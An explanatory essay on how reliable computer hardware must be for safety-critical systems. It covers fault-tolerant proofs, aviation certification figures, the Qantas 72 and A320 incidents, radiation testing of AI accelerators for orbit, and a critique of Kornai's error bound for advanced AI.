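The gain from allowing one fault can be large. Take the ordinary host from earlier sections, with 10⁻⁵ faults an hour, and suppose that all its faults are of the kind in the model and arrive independently. Over 1,000 hours, the chance of at least one fault is about 10⁻², and the chance of two or more is about

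(10⁻²)² ÷ 2 = 5 × 10⁻⁵.

This proof applies until the second fault, while an ordinary proof applies only until the first. The remaining doubt due to the host therefore falls by a factor of 200, but the program may now stop before finishing.

The calculation does not work for defective chips, because a lasting defect causes many faults and the theorem covers only one. On the two Alibaba processors that probably had a faulty arctangent instruction, the green and blue computations could get the same wrong angle, and the comparison would pass.

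The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware has no faults. Running two copies of the kernel and comparing their outputs would catch many hardware errors, but the theorem about a single copy does not cover the pair. A proof for the pair would also have to cover both the comparison and the mechanism that keeps the copies synchronized when a signal from a device reaches them at slightly different times.

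### Bounding the probability of a wrong result

Some programs can tolerate an occasional error, and their owners may prefer cheaper or more energy-efficient hardware to perfect results. *Verifying Quantitative Reliability for Programs That Execute on Unreliable Hardware* (Carbin, Misailovic and Rinard, 2013) presents Rely, a programming language for such programs. The programmer marks the operations and variables that may use unreliable hardware and states how reliable each result must be. A separate file lists the probability that each kind of operation works correctly. Rely uses these probabilities to check whether the program meets its reliability requirements.

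In these proofs, the reliability of a result is the probability that it equals the result of the same program on perfect hardware. A bug that makes every answer wrong does not lower this probability, because the program would give the same wrong answers on perfect hardware. Littlewood and Rushby's probability of perfection covers design faults but not hardware faults.

One example comes from a video encoder. To save space, the encoder describes each small block of pixels by its difference from a similar block in an earlier frame. The program compares the current block with 20 earlier ones, each 16 by 16 pixels, and picks the one with the smallest sum of squared differences. If it picks the wrong block, the video file becomes slightly larger or the picture quality slightly worse.

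Suppose that each unreliable operation fails with probability 10⁻⁷. The program performs 2,564 of them per block, ten for each of the 256 pixels and four more, which makes 51,280 for 20 blocks. The chance that all of them work is

(1 − 10⁻⁷)^51,280 ≈ 0.994885.

The programmer required 0.99, so the program passes. The true reliability is higher, because the calculation counts every fault as a failure even if the program still picks the right block.

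Smith, Hsu and Albarghouthi (2018), in *Trace Abstraction Modulo Probability*, analysed the same program with a more general method. They proved that the probability of any fault is at most

1.4 × 10⁻⁶ × blocks × height × width.

A programmer can use this formula to find out how much work the program can do before it becomes too unreliable.

| Blocks | Size in pixels | Failure at most | Reliability at least |
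|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 × 16 | 0.0072 | 0.9928 |
| 25 | 16 × 16 | 0.0090 | 0.9910 |
| 28 | 16 × 16 | 0.0100 | 0.98996 |
| 20 | 32 × 32 | 0.0287 | 0.9713 |

With 25 blocks, the reliability stays above 0.99, and the formula would even allow 27.

For 20 blocks, Smith and colleagues get a slightly lower reliability figure than Rely, and they attribute the difference to not assuming independent failures. That can explain only a small part of it. Adding up Rely's 51,280 failure probabilities, which is valid whether or not the failures are independent, gives 0.005128, and so a reliability of 0.994872. This is almost the same as Rely's result, so dropping the independence assumption lowers the figure very little when failures are this rare. Most of the difference must come from the formula, which allows for 14 possible failures per pixel instead of ten.

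The bound holds for a processor picked at random, but a particular processor can fail far more often. Suppose that one processor in 1,000 is defective and gets one operation in 10,000 wrong, while the others never err. The average failure rate is again 10⁻⁷ per operation. On a processor picked at random, the search goes wrong with a probability of about 0.1 percent, which is within the bound of 0.5 percent. On a defective processor, however, more than 99 percent of searches go wrong.

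Loops with no fixed limit on the number of passes are also difficult to analyze. If a faulty operation can affect a value that the program carries from one pass to the next, the value becomes less reliable with every pass, so Rely can only give it a reliability of zero. For a robot's control program, the analysis therefore has to treat each control cycle separately or limit the number of cycles.

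A later method can handle some loops without a fixed limit on the number of steps. *Quantitative Analysis of Assertion Violations in Probabilistic Programs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a random walk. A counter starts at 1, and each step raises it by 1 with probability 0.75 or lowers it by 1 with probability 0.25, until it reaches 100. The host fails with probability p = 10⁻⁷ at each step. The number of steps has no upper limit, but the counter rises by 0.5 per step on average, so it takes about 198 steps to get from 1 to 100.

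Their method looks for a function f(x) that is never more than 1 and satisfies

f(x) ≤ (1 − p) × [0.75 f(x + 1) + 0.25 f(x − 1)].

In words, the value at x is no more than the average value after the next step, reduced by the chance that the host fails. If the walk is certain to end eventually, any such function is a lower bound on the probability of finishing without a fault from position x. The software finds

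f(x) = exp(2 × 10⁻⁷ x − 2 × 10⁻⁵),

which gives about 0.99998 at the start. This agrees with the rough estimate of 198 steps at 10⁻⁷ each.

For a steering command, it may be enough to know that the value is probably within a safe range. *Probabilistic Interval Analysis of Unreliable Programs* (Das and Dey, 2024) describes a method for calculating such probabilities. The method assumes that failures are independent and that a failed operation is equally likely to return any possible value. The second assumption fits real defects poorly, because many of the wrong numbers in Alibaba's survey were close to the right ones, while a random 32-bit number would nearly always be far from a value of ordinary size.

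These proofs still require some reliable hardware. Carbin and colleagues assume that the processor fetches and decodes instructions correctly and jumps only to the right places. The program must also reliably check that it stays within the bounds of its arrays. Otherwise one wrong number could make it overwrite unrelated data, and the calculations about the arithmetic would no longer apply.

### Recovering from any state

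In 1974 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described a different kind of guarantee, called self-stabilisation. A self-stabilising system returns to correct behaviour from any state within a finite number of steps, without needing to detect that something went wrong. It then keeps behaving correctly as long as nothing disturbs it again.

His best-known example is a ring of machines that take turns. Imagine four robots, numbered 0 to 3, that share a narrow corridor. A robot may enter only if it has the "token", and exactly one robot should have it at any time. Each robot stores a number from 0 to 3 and can read the number of the robot before it in the ring. (The one before robot 0 is robot 3.)

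- Robot 0 has the token if its number equals robot 3's. When it has finished in the corridor, it adds 1 to its number, going from 3 back to 0.
- Each of the other robots has the token if its number differs from that of the robot before it. When it has finished, it copies that robot's number.

If all four numbers are 2, robot 0 has the token. It changes its number to 3, which gives the token to robot 1. Robot 1 copies the 3, which gives the token to robot 2, and so on round the ring.

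Now suppose that faults change the numbers to 3, 1, 0 and 2, so that three robots have a token at once. The table shows one way the ring can recover, with one robot moving at a time.

| Event | Robot 0 | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Robots with a token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the faults | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Robot 3 copies | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 2 |
| Robot 2 copies | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 3 |
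| Robot 1 copies | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2, 3 |
| Robot 3 copies | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The ring recovers whatever the numbers are and whichever robot moves first. There is always at least one token, because if robots 1, 2 and 3 have none, all four numbers are equal and robot 0 has one. The number of tokens never rises, because a robot that moves loses its own token and can give one only to the next robot.

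The last step is to show that the extra tokens disappear. Robots 1 to 3 only copy numbers, so they soon run out of moves unless robot 0 produces a new number. Robot 0 therefore keeps moving. The other three robots hold at most three of the four possible numbers, so robot 0 eventually reaches one that none of them has. It cannot move again until robot 3 has that number, which robots 1 and 2 must copy first. By then all four robots hold the same number, and only one token is left.

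The theorem covers any number of wrong bits in the stored numbers, far more than the single fault allowed for in typed assembly language. But it gives no protection during recovery. With three tokens in the ring, three robots may enter the corridor together, so they still need sensors to avoid collisions. The faults must also pause long enough for the ring to settle.

The proof assumes that every robot still follows its rule. If a flipped bit damages the instruction that makes robot 2 copy its neighbour's number, the token may stop at that robot permanently. Keeping the program in read-only memory makes this less likely, but the processor that executes it can still be defective.

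Peter Gács addressed this weakness in the 1980s with a cellular automaton, a row of simple cells that all update by the same rule, each using only its own state and those of its neighbours. In his construction, any cell has a small probability of taking a wrong state at any step. These errors can continue forever and can corrupt any stored information, including the information that organises the repairs. The row can still carry out a long computation reliably, because groups of cells act together as larger and more reliable cells, which form still larger groups. The construction is extremely complicated and serves as a proof that such a machine can exist. Its fault model assumes that errors are rare and uncoordinated and that each cell normally goes on following the rule, so it does not cover cells that break down permanently.

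### Finding the bits that matter

Protecting a whole program may slow it too much. *FastFlip* (Joshi, Singh and colleagues, 2024) cites two systems that duplicate instructions on ordinary processors and lengthen the running time by 41 and 29 percent on average. Programmers can reduce this slowdown by duplicating only the instructions where an error would do the most harm.

To find those instructions, researchers flip every bit in every register at every step, one flip per run, and record what happens. Testing even a small program this way can take thousands of processor-hours. FastFlip divides the program into sections, tests each one separately, and then calculates how much later sections can magnify an error. In one matrix calculation, an error from the first section could grow by a factor of up to about 4,175 by the final result, while an error from the last section did not grow at all.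 When a programmer changes one section, the others usually need no new tests, so FastFlip analyzed modified programs 3.2 times as fast on average.

*BEC* (Ko and Burgstaller, 2024) presents a method that analyses a program before it runs to find which bit flips have no effect, and so need no test, and which have the same effect as each other. Suppose a program keeps only the lowest bit of a four-bit number and then checks whether the result is zero. After the first step the other three bits should be 0, and a flip in any of them makes the result non-zero, so one test can cover all three. The method saved 13.7 percent of the tests on average. It can also reorder instructions so that fewer bits are exposed at any time, which reduced the programs' vulnerability by 4.9 percent on average without adding any instructions.

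These gains are modest and come with weaker guarantees than the theorems above. FastFlip analyses a program on a particular input, and often estimates from samples how much a section of the program magnifies errors. Both methods assume a single flipped bit per run.

### The fault model is an assumption too

A model that includes faults still differs from the real machine. A sceptic can say that the proof has replaced the assumption of perfect hardware with the assumption that hardware fails in ways that make the proof easier.

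In *Resilience in Numerical Methods*, Elliott, Hoemmen and Mueller (2014) objected to the practice of flipping random bits because nobody knew whether real faults behave like that. They added that random flips tend to show how a program behaves on average, whereas its designers need to know the worst case. They also argued that finding out a flipped bit can spoil the result doesn't teach a programmer how to write a better program.

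The objection was strong in 2014 and has proved partly right, because later data from Alibaba and ByteDance show that random bit flips are a poor model of a defective processor.

But the same data also show that researchers can test a fault model against real machines and replace it if it is wrong, which answers the sceptic's objection. Researchers can also reduce how much a proof assumes. Typed assembly language already allows any wrong value in a register, so it does not matter which bits flip. Rely's analysis depends on how often an operation fails but not on what wrong value it returns, and the proof for the token ring depends on neither.

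Elliott and colleagues propose to weaken the assumption for numerical programs by allowing errors of any size in the calculations. The program then rejects impossible results using checks that need little computation, and only a small part of it has to run reliably. For example, suppose an unreliable solver returns x = 2 for the equation 4x = 10. The reliable part calculates that 4 × 2 is 2 short of 10 and calls the solver for a correction, which should be 0.5. A fault makes the solver return −7, which would change x to −5 and make 4x miss 10 by 30. Because this error is larger than before, the reliable part rejects the correction and calls the solver again. It accepts a final answer only when the equation holds. If the solver returns the same error every time, the program may never finish, but it will not accept a wrong answer.

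This works for equations because checking a solution is much easier than finding one. A robot that has to recognise a pedestrian has no such check. Errors can also occur outside the numbers, for example in a loop counter or a memory address. Elliott and colleagues expect such an error either to produce a wrong number, which their method allows for, or to crash the program. They consider it exceptionally unlikely that the program would keep running in an unpredictable state, but this is again an empirical claim, based on experience.

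A fault model has to exclude some faults. If any part of the machine could do anything at any time, the machine would be certain to meet only a specification that permits all behaviour, like Ladkin's example of a robot that turns left or does not. Some component always has to work, but it can be very small. In typed assembly language, the most delicate one is the circuit that carries out the blue store, because the proof does not cover a fault between the circuit's comparison and its write. Perry and colleagues leave it to the chip's designers to protect that circuit or acknowledge the vulnerability.

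## Hardware faults in aircraft, cars and spacecraft

Aviation regulators limit designers' choice of fault model. Under *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, designers have to assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and the aircraft must still be able to fly on and land safely. They also have to assume further failures on the same flight unless they can show that the combination is "extremely improbable". The European rules for large aircraft follow the same principle. According to the training company Sassofia (2024), they define "extremely improbable" for a catastrophic failure condition as an average of at most one occurrence per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour).

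### Where the billion hours come from

The figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour comes from old accident statistics. Vertical, a helicopter magazine, gives a worldwide rate of about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. If a tenth of them involved the aircraft's systems, that makes four such accidents per ten million hours. The objective for new designs was less than one per ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, a typical large aircraft is assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each is allotted a hundredth of the total, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

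The figure of 100 is a round guess. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions could meet the target for each one and still have a total rate of 10⁻⁶, ten times the objective.

In the units of the earlier sections, 10⁻⁹ per hour is 1 FIT. A single memory chip in the Jaguar supercomputer had about 66 FIT, and the ordinary host in the examples has 10,000, so no single computer comes close. Three ordinary hosts with a perfect majority vote can just about manage it. If all three work at take-off, each has a 3 × 10⁻⁵ chance of failing during a three-hour flight, and the chance of losing the majority is

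3 × (3 × 10⁻⁵)² = 2.7 × 10⁻⁹,

or 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. But this leaves almost no room for common-cause failures. If one host failure in 10,000 affected all three computers, such failures alone would use up the whole 10⁻⁹.

### Why design mistakes have no failure rate

Calculations like this cover parts that break at known rates. Certification treats design mistakes separately, as does the general standard IEC 61508. DO-178C, the aviation industry's guidance for software, requires developers to trace, review and test their work, and the requirements get stricter as the possible consequences get worse. It sets no failure rate for a program. ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to cars, also distinguishes random hardware failures from design mistakes.

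The reason is that nobody can test a complete system for long enough to show a rate of 10⁻⁹. A billion hours is

1,000,000,000 ÷ 8,766 ≈ 114,000 years.

A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 114 years to accumulate a billion flight hours. Even if no failures occurred in that time, the record would not establish that the system averages at most one failure per billion hours, because a system with exactly that rate has a 37 percent chance of getting through a billion hours without a failure. Ruling out a higher rate with 95 percent confidence takes about three billion failure-free hours, and if the design changes, the earlier hours may no longer count as evidence.

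Hardware engineers avoid this problem by testing individual parts. A failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour can be measured in a few hundred thousand hours of operation, which a few hundred computers can log in six weeks. Engineers then use the voting formula to calculate a figure near 10⁻⁹ for the whole system. Nobody has observed that figure directly, so it depends on the assumption that the computers fail independently. The same method does not work for software, because separately written programs do not fail independently, as Knight and Leveson found.

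### Bit flips fall under both routes

A flipped bit is a hardware fault, but whether it does any harm often depends on the program. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026), a software engineer who helped write DO-178C, discusses this overlap. He explains that airliners rely mainly on redundant computers, usually with ECC memory as well, instead of radiation-hardened chips, which are bigger, heavier and slower and use more power.

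Software can add another layer of protection. When Daniels worked on the landing gear system of the Airbus A380, the European regulator required the software to protect against bit flips. His team kept three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits inverted, so the number 5 would be stored as 00000101, 00000101 and 11111010. If one copy changes, the program restores it from the other two. The inverted copy also helps when a fault hits all three. If all three are set to zero, the two plain copies read 0 and the third reads 255 when inverted back, so the program detects the fault. With three plain copies, it would miss the fault because they would all still match.

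Guidance that accompanies DO-178C lists many such habits, including repeating calculations, rewriting outputs in every cycle and avoiding tests for equality. Avoiding equality tests can limit the damage from a flipped bit. For example, suppose a loop counts upwards and stops when an eight-bit counter equals 100. If the highest bit flips when the counter is at 90, the counter becomes 218 and the loop keeps running. A loop that stops when the counter is *at least* 100 would end at once. The two loops behave identically on hardware that never fails, so an ordinary correctness proof does not distinguish between them.

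### Cars can stop

A car's large advantage over an aircraft is that it can pull over. Suppose a driverless car has two ordinary hosts, each of which detects its own breakdown, and the car needs one minute to stop safely after losing one. The first breakdown has a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The chance that the other host fails within the minute is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, so the car loses both at a rate of roughly 3 × 10⁻¹² per hour. An aircraft with the same pair and three hours still to fly would lose both about 180 times as often.

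The calculation does not hold if a computer can produce wrong results without the fault being detected. If 1 percent of the controlling computer's failures are silent, they occur at 10⁻⁷ per hour, some 30,000 times the rate at which the car loses both hosts. Ten million such cars, each driven for an hour a day, would average one silent failure a day. Detecting faults therefore matters far more for a car than surviving them for long, and there may be no driver to notice an undetected fault.

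### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet. It had three air data inertial reference units, which measure the aircraft's motion and the surrounding air and send the values to other systems. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, one of these units began to send intermittent wrong values, or spikes, on all flight parameters. Two minutes later the flight control computers reacted to spikes in the angle-of-attack data and pitched the aircraft down.

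The manoeuvre injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers. The ATSB initially listed a flight attendant and at least 13 passengers as seriously injured. Most of the injured passengers were seated without their seatbelts fastened.

The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If it gets too large, the wing loses lift, so lowering the nose would have been sensible if the reading had been true. The ATSB established early on that the other two units kept working correctly, so the computers had good data to compare with the bad. The algorithm that processed the readings still let some of the spikes through. The flyingpenguin blog post *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72* quotes the investigators' explanation that the algorithm was generally very effective but could not handle several spikes from one unit that came 1.2 seconds apart.

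A simplified filter shows how timing can defeat a check. Suppose the computer rejects any sudden jump, keeps using the last good value for 1.2 seconds, and then accepts the next reading, whatever it is. If the true angle is 2 degrees, one brief spike to 50 degrees does no harm, because the reading has returned to 2 by the time the 1.2 seconds are up. But if a second spike arrives exactly 1.2 seconds after the first, the computer accepts 50 degrees as the true angle.

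So the accident required both a rare hardware fault and a weakness in the design. The ATSB knew of two other occasions when a unit behaved similarly, and neither led to an upset. Airbus redesigned the algorithm, which removes the danger from spikes of this kind even if their cause is unknown.

The cause of the spikes is unknown, so accounts that present Flight 72 as a cosmic-ray accident go beyond the evidence. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* reports that the investigation attributed them only to a "rare type of internal or external trigger event". That wording would fit a particle strike, an electrical disturbance or an elusive defect inside the unit. For years people suspected a naval radio station near the flight path, but the investigators did not adopt that explanation. As in Schaerbeek, a bit flip that leaves no trace in the hardware is hard to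 confirm afterwards, and Flight 72 lacks the power-of-two error that pointed to one there.

It was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. One event in 28 million hours is 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, but a single event is weak evidence of the true rate, which could plausibly be anywhere between about 10⁻⁹ and 2 × 10⁻⁷. The record before the accident was no better a guide, since by the rule of n ÷ (n + m), 28 million hours without such a failure would have given less than a 3 percent chance of another billion hours without one.

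Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008* lists the ATSB's finding that the unit's manufacturer had not identified the spikes as a way the unit could fail. A calculated failure rate includes only the kinds of failure that analysts have identified.

### The A320 recall of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating. According to its account, reproduced on the independent site NTSB Reports (2025), the aircraft lost about 100 feet, four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. According to a preliminary notice from the French investigators, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, the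 dive lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and it probably happened during a switchover of the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control the aircraft's pitch and roll.

Four weeks later, on 28 November, Airbus asked airlines to act at once, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA made the action compulsory. Airlines had to return ELACs running a recent version of the software, L104, to the previous version, L103+, before the aircraft's next passenger flight. Although the drop had been only 100 feet, EASA feared that in the worst case the elevators could move on their own and overload the aircraft's structure.

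Kammel and Philip (2025) put the number of jets at about 6,000. The aviation news service ch-aviation reported that newer aircraft needed only a return to the old software, which took a few hours, while older ones needed different hardware. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 US aircraft might need the change, at three hours of labour each. Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* later reported, citing Airbus, that fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting.

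### What investigators have established about the A320

Airbus (2025) stated that analysis of the event had revealed that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls", but it did not state that radiation had corrupted any data on Flight 1230. Many people nonetheless remember solar radiation as the reason 6,000 planes were grounded.

The NTSB and EASA are more cautious still. The NTSB's account lists a concern that Airbus found with the ELAC software design as a "possible contributing factor". EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order on 8 July 2026, uses the same phrase for a malfunction of the ELAC. Neither text mentions radiation. Daniels wrote in May 2026 that the NTSB was still investigating, that Airbus had released nothing further, and that outsiders could only guess at the cause.

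News reports have tended to drop these qualifications. Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* replaced "possible" with "probable", and Nautilus' *Extreme Space Weather Could Delay Your Next Flight* said the dive was linked to the solar activity behind an aurora seen across the United States, a link no investigator has reported.

On the newer aircraft, the same computers went back into service with the older program. Airbus and the regulators evidently think that the hardware is acceptable and that the newer program handles something badly. The cause may be a flipped bit, as Airbus's statement suggests, but returning to the older version would also remove an ordinary software bug in L104.

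Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other computers did not cross-check, and that it lacked protections like the triple copies on the A380. *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, reports that Thales, which makes the ELAC, apparently told Reuters it was not responsible for that function's software. Daniels also infers from the quick failure of L104 that bit flips must be fairly common in flight and that most avionics withstand them. He may well be right, but a single incident with an unsettled cause is weak evidence. The A380 landing gear computers record every corrupted value they repair, and those records would be much better evidence.

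Solar storms temporarily raise the radiation at cruising altitude. Nautilus reports that University of Surrey researchers estimate the most intense storm they studied would have given passengers on a transatlantic flight 5 to 10 millisieverts in a few hours, more than they would get from two years of natural radiation. The researchers propose a radiation scale to help airlines decide when to delay or reroute flights.

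Such a surge matters more for redundant computers than its effect on the yearly average suggests. If a storm raised the rate of upsets a hundredfold, the chance that two of three computers were wrong at once would rise about ten-thousandfold, because that chance grows with the square of the rate.

### Hardened and commercial chips in orbit

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) describes two ways radiation harms the electronics in satellites, which fly above the atmosphere. The total dose, measured in rads (a unit of absorbed energy), builds up over the years and slowly degrades the chip. Single particles also flip bits.

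A radiation-hardened processor resists both, but it costs more and uses manufacturing technology several generations old. Although Starlink's satellites use hardened versions of two commercial chips, *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* rules out hardening for affordable AI computing in orbit.

The alternative is to fly ordinary chips and tolerate their errors. NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity used commercial parts, and *Space-CIM* (2026) reports that an Nvidia H100 accelerator has trained nanoGPT, a small language model, in space. This shows that the hardware can work there, but doesn't establish its error rate.

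*AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) treats the choice between hardened and commercial hardware as one to make separately for each function. A satellite might keep a small hardened processor for the functions it must not lose, run its neural networks on a commercial accelerator, and have other parts check the accelerator's outputs. Bloomfield and Rushby favour a similar arrangement, with a guard around a learned component.

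### A Google accelerator in a proton beam

*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed public test, which was done for Google's Project Suncatcher, a plan for data centres made of solar-powered satellites. The researchers exposed a Trillium TPU, one of Google's AI accelerators, and its host computer to a beam of 67-million-electronvolt protons. They calculated that, behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium, the chip would receive about 150 rads a year in the intended orbit, or 750 rads over a five-year mission. Their weakest beam delivered that dose in about six hours.

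The accumulated dose did little damage. The high-bandwidth memory began to behave irregularly after 2,000 rads, nearly three times the mission's dose. Everything else kept working at doses up to 15,000 rads, the highest any one chip received.

Bit flips were more of a problem. The table converts the measured doses into times in orbit.

| Event | Average dose per event | Time between events at 150 rads a year |
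|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption | about 17 rads | 41 days |
| Uncorrectable memory error | 44 rads | 107 days |
| Crash caused by the host's memory | 400 rads | 2.7 years |
| Crash caused by the host's processor | 450 rads | 3 years |
| Crash of the accelerator | 5,000 rads | 33 years |

One rad in this beam corresponds to 7.9 million protons per square centimetre, so it took about 134 million protons per square centimetre to cause one silent corruption. The chip behaves as if it had a single vulnerable spot smaller than one square micrometre.

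These figures are useful, but the beam contained only protons. Radiation in orbit also includes heavier nuclei from galactic cosmic rays, which free much more charge along their tracks. The memory's firmware also did not reliably report the errors it corrected, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could not tell how close the errors came to exceeding what its error-correcting code could handle.

### Answering questions in orbit, and training there

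Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that the silent corruptions would cause about one failure in three million inferences if the chip handles one a second, which they consider probably acceptable. That rate probably is acceptable for a chatbot, but the estimate assumes that each corruption spoils one answer. A flip in a stored weight would affect every answer until the program reloads the weight. A low rate per inference also does not help a machine that acts on its outputs. A satellite that makes ten decisions a second would get only one in about 36 million wrong, but it would still make a wrong decision every 41 days.

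Training is harder. On the ground, Meta noticed six silent corruptions in 54 days on 16,384 accelerators. The same number of TPUs in orbit would have, at the measured rate,

16,384 ÷ 41.4 days ≈ 396 a day,

or one every three and a half minutes or so. Uncorrectable memory errors would interrupt the work about every nine minutes, compared with every 18 hours in Meta's case. The two clusters use different chips, so the comparison is rough. Still, a gap this wide suggests that today's training methods would not work in orbit without much stronger protection. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say that the effect on training needs further study.

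The errors in orbit would at least be easier to handle than those of defective chips, because they would occur at random on every healthy chip. Testing chips before launch would not prevent them, but running each calculation twice on the same chip and comparing the results would catch nearly all of them, because a second particle is very unlikely to cause the same error. This would take up half the computing power, or less if the program repeats only the most important calculations.

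*AI Infrastructure in Space* recommends adjusting such protection to the conditions. A satellite could scrub its memory and save its progress more often where its orbit passes through more radiation, or when its error counts rise. It should also accept secure software updates after launch. This is sensible, but updates can carry risks too, as the A320's problem apparently began with one.

Lasting defects are still a problem, and they are worse in orbit than on the ground because nobody can replace a failed chip on a satellite by hand, as Google's technicians do with TPUs. The simplest solution that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues offer is to launch spares. These would have to cover both the chips that break and the chips that keep running but calculate wrongly. ByteDance's engineers found the second kind hard to identify even in a data centre, where they had physical access to the machines.

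## How reliable the hardware of an advanced AI would have to be

The aviation target of one catastrophe per billion flight hours is meant for accidents that can kill a few hundred people. An AI whose mistake could kill everyone would presumably have to meet a stricter target. In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, Kornai (2014) tried to calculate that target for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means artificial agents at least as autonomous and rational as humans. He concluded that such an AI may make no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ logic operations. He argued that no physical safety device comes close to that, so only a mathematical guarantee would be enough.

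### Kornai's limit and its arithmetic

Kornai borrows a rule from the design of radioactive equipment, which should emit far less radiation than the natural background. For AI, he uses the natural risk of mass extinction as the background. Five great extinctions happened in the past half billion years, or about one every 10⁸ years. An AI that could cause extinction should therefore do so by mistake no more than once in 10⁸ years.

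To turn this into an error rate per operation, he assumes the fastest conceivable processor, which performs one operation per Planck time. This is about 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, and physicists often treat it as the shortest meaningful interval. Kornai puts the processor's speed at 10⁵⁶ operations a year, which gives

10⁸ × 10⁵⁶ = 10⁶⁴ operations per permitted error.

The figure of 10⁵⁶ is too high. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so the processor performs

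3.16 × 10⁷ ÷ (5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴) ≈ 6 × 10⁵⁰ operations a year.

An example in the main text of Kornai's paper implies about 10⁵¹, so the appendix probably contains a slip. He also rounds to 10¹⁷ operations a year for present-day computers, which perform about a billion a second.

| Assumed speed | Operations a year | Permitted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Kornai's Planck figure | 10⁵⁶ | one in 10⁶⁴ |
| Planck figure, corrected | 6 × 10⁵⁰ | one in 6 × 10⁵⁸ |
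| Kornai's figure for present-day computers | 10¹⁷ | one in 10²⁵ |

The last column varies by 39 powers of ten, but every row expresses the same requirement of one catastrophic error in 100 million years. A faster processor performs more operations in that time, so a smaller share of them can be allowed to go wrong. An hourly limit is simpler because it doesn't depend on the processor's speed. A hundred million years is about 8.8 × 10¹¹ hours, so the limit is 1.1 × 10⁻¹² per hour, or 0.0011 FIT. That is nearly 900 times stricter than the aviation target, but engineers can work with it.

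The limit of about 10⁻¹² per hour applies to a single AI. If a million of them ran at once, each could use up only a millionth of that limit, or about 10⁻¹⁸ per hour. Kornai also allows for a safety factor.

The background risk is uncertain as well. Kornai assumes that the next mass extinction would kill a billion people and gets an average of ten deaths a year, far fewer than the 500 or so caused by hornets, wasps and bees. He also cites an estimate of 3,500 deaths a year from meteorites alone, but chose the lower figure to be strict. In an online discussion of an earlier version of the paper, also titled *Bounding the impact of AGI*, a commenter objected that such averages ignore the future generations that an extinction would prevent. The commenter still expected a better estimate of natural risk to loosen the limit by a few powers of ten.

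### An ordinary computer against the limit

Suppose that a host has 1,000 FIT of silent errors and performs a billion operations a second. (The FIT rate is again a round number for the sake of the arithmetic.) It makes one silent error per million hours, and in that time it performs

10⁶ × 3,600 × 10⁹ = 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

This host would have to make 10⁴⁵ times fewer errors per operation to meet a limit of one error in 10⁶⁴ operations. It makes one silent error in 114 years, which is about 880,000 times the limit of one in 100 million years.

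Even that factor overstates the problem, because Kornai's limit is calculated as if every wrong operation caused an extinction. Most errors in a neural network disappear before they reach the output. An error would cause an extinction only if it changed an output, the changed output led to a drastic action, and nobody could stop the action in time. Suppose the chance of the first is one in 100, the chance of the second given the first is one in 100, and the chance of the third given the other two is one in 1,000. Then one silent error in ten million would be catastrophic. The limit allows one in 880,000, so this host would meet it without any redundancy.

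These three chances are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the last one. The real chances also depend heavily on the system's design. If a single stored bit decides whether a missile launches, a flip in that bit skips most of the steps between an error and a disaster. An AI that can only send recommendations to a committee has many more of those steps.

Redundancy can lower the error rate further, and on paper it can even reach Kornai's original figure. With computers that get one calculation in 1,000 wrong, five nested levels of three-way voting are enough. The host above is much better than that. Its error rate is p = 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ per operation, so two levels, or nine copies, would give

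(1/3)(3p)⁴ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁷³.

A device can be very reliable without being precise, so Kornai's reason for thinking that physics cannot reach the required safety level of 10⁻⁶⁴ is weak. He points out that physicists know the best-measured quantities to about 12 digits and the gravitational constant to only four, and that one more digit takes at least two decades of work. From this he infers a gap of over 50 powers of ten between physical devices and the required safety. But a memory cell works as long as its charge stays on the right side of a threshold, so nobody needs to know the charge to 64 digits. Kornai distinguishes the precision of a theory from its reliability earlier in the paper, but his comparison mixes the two.

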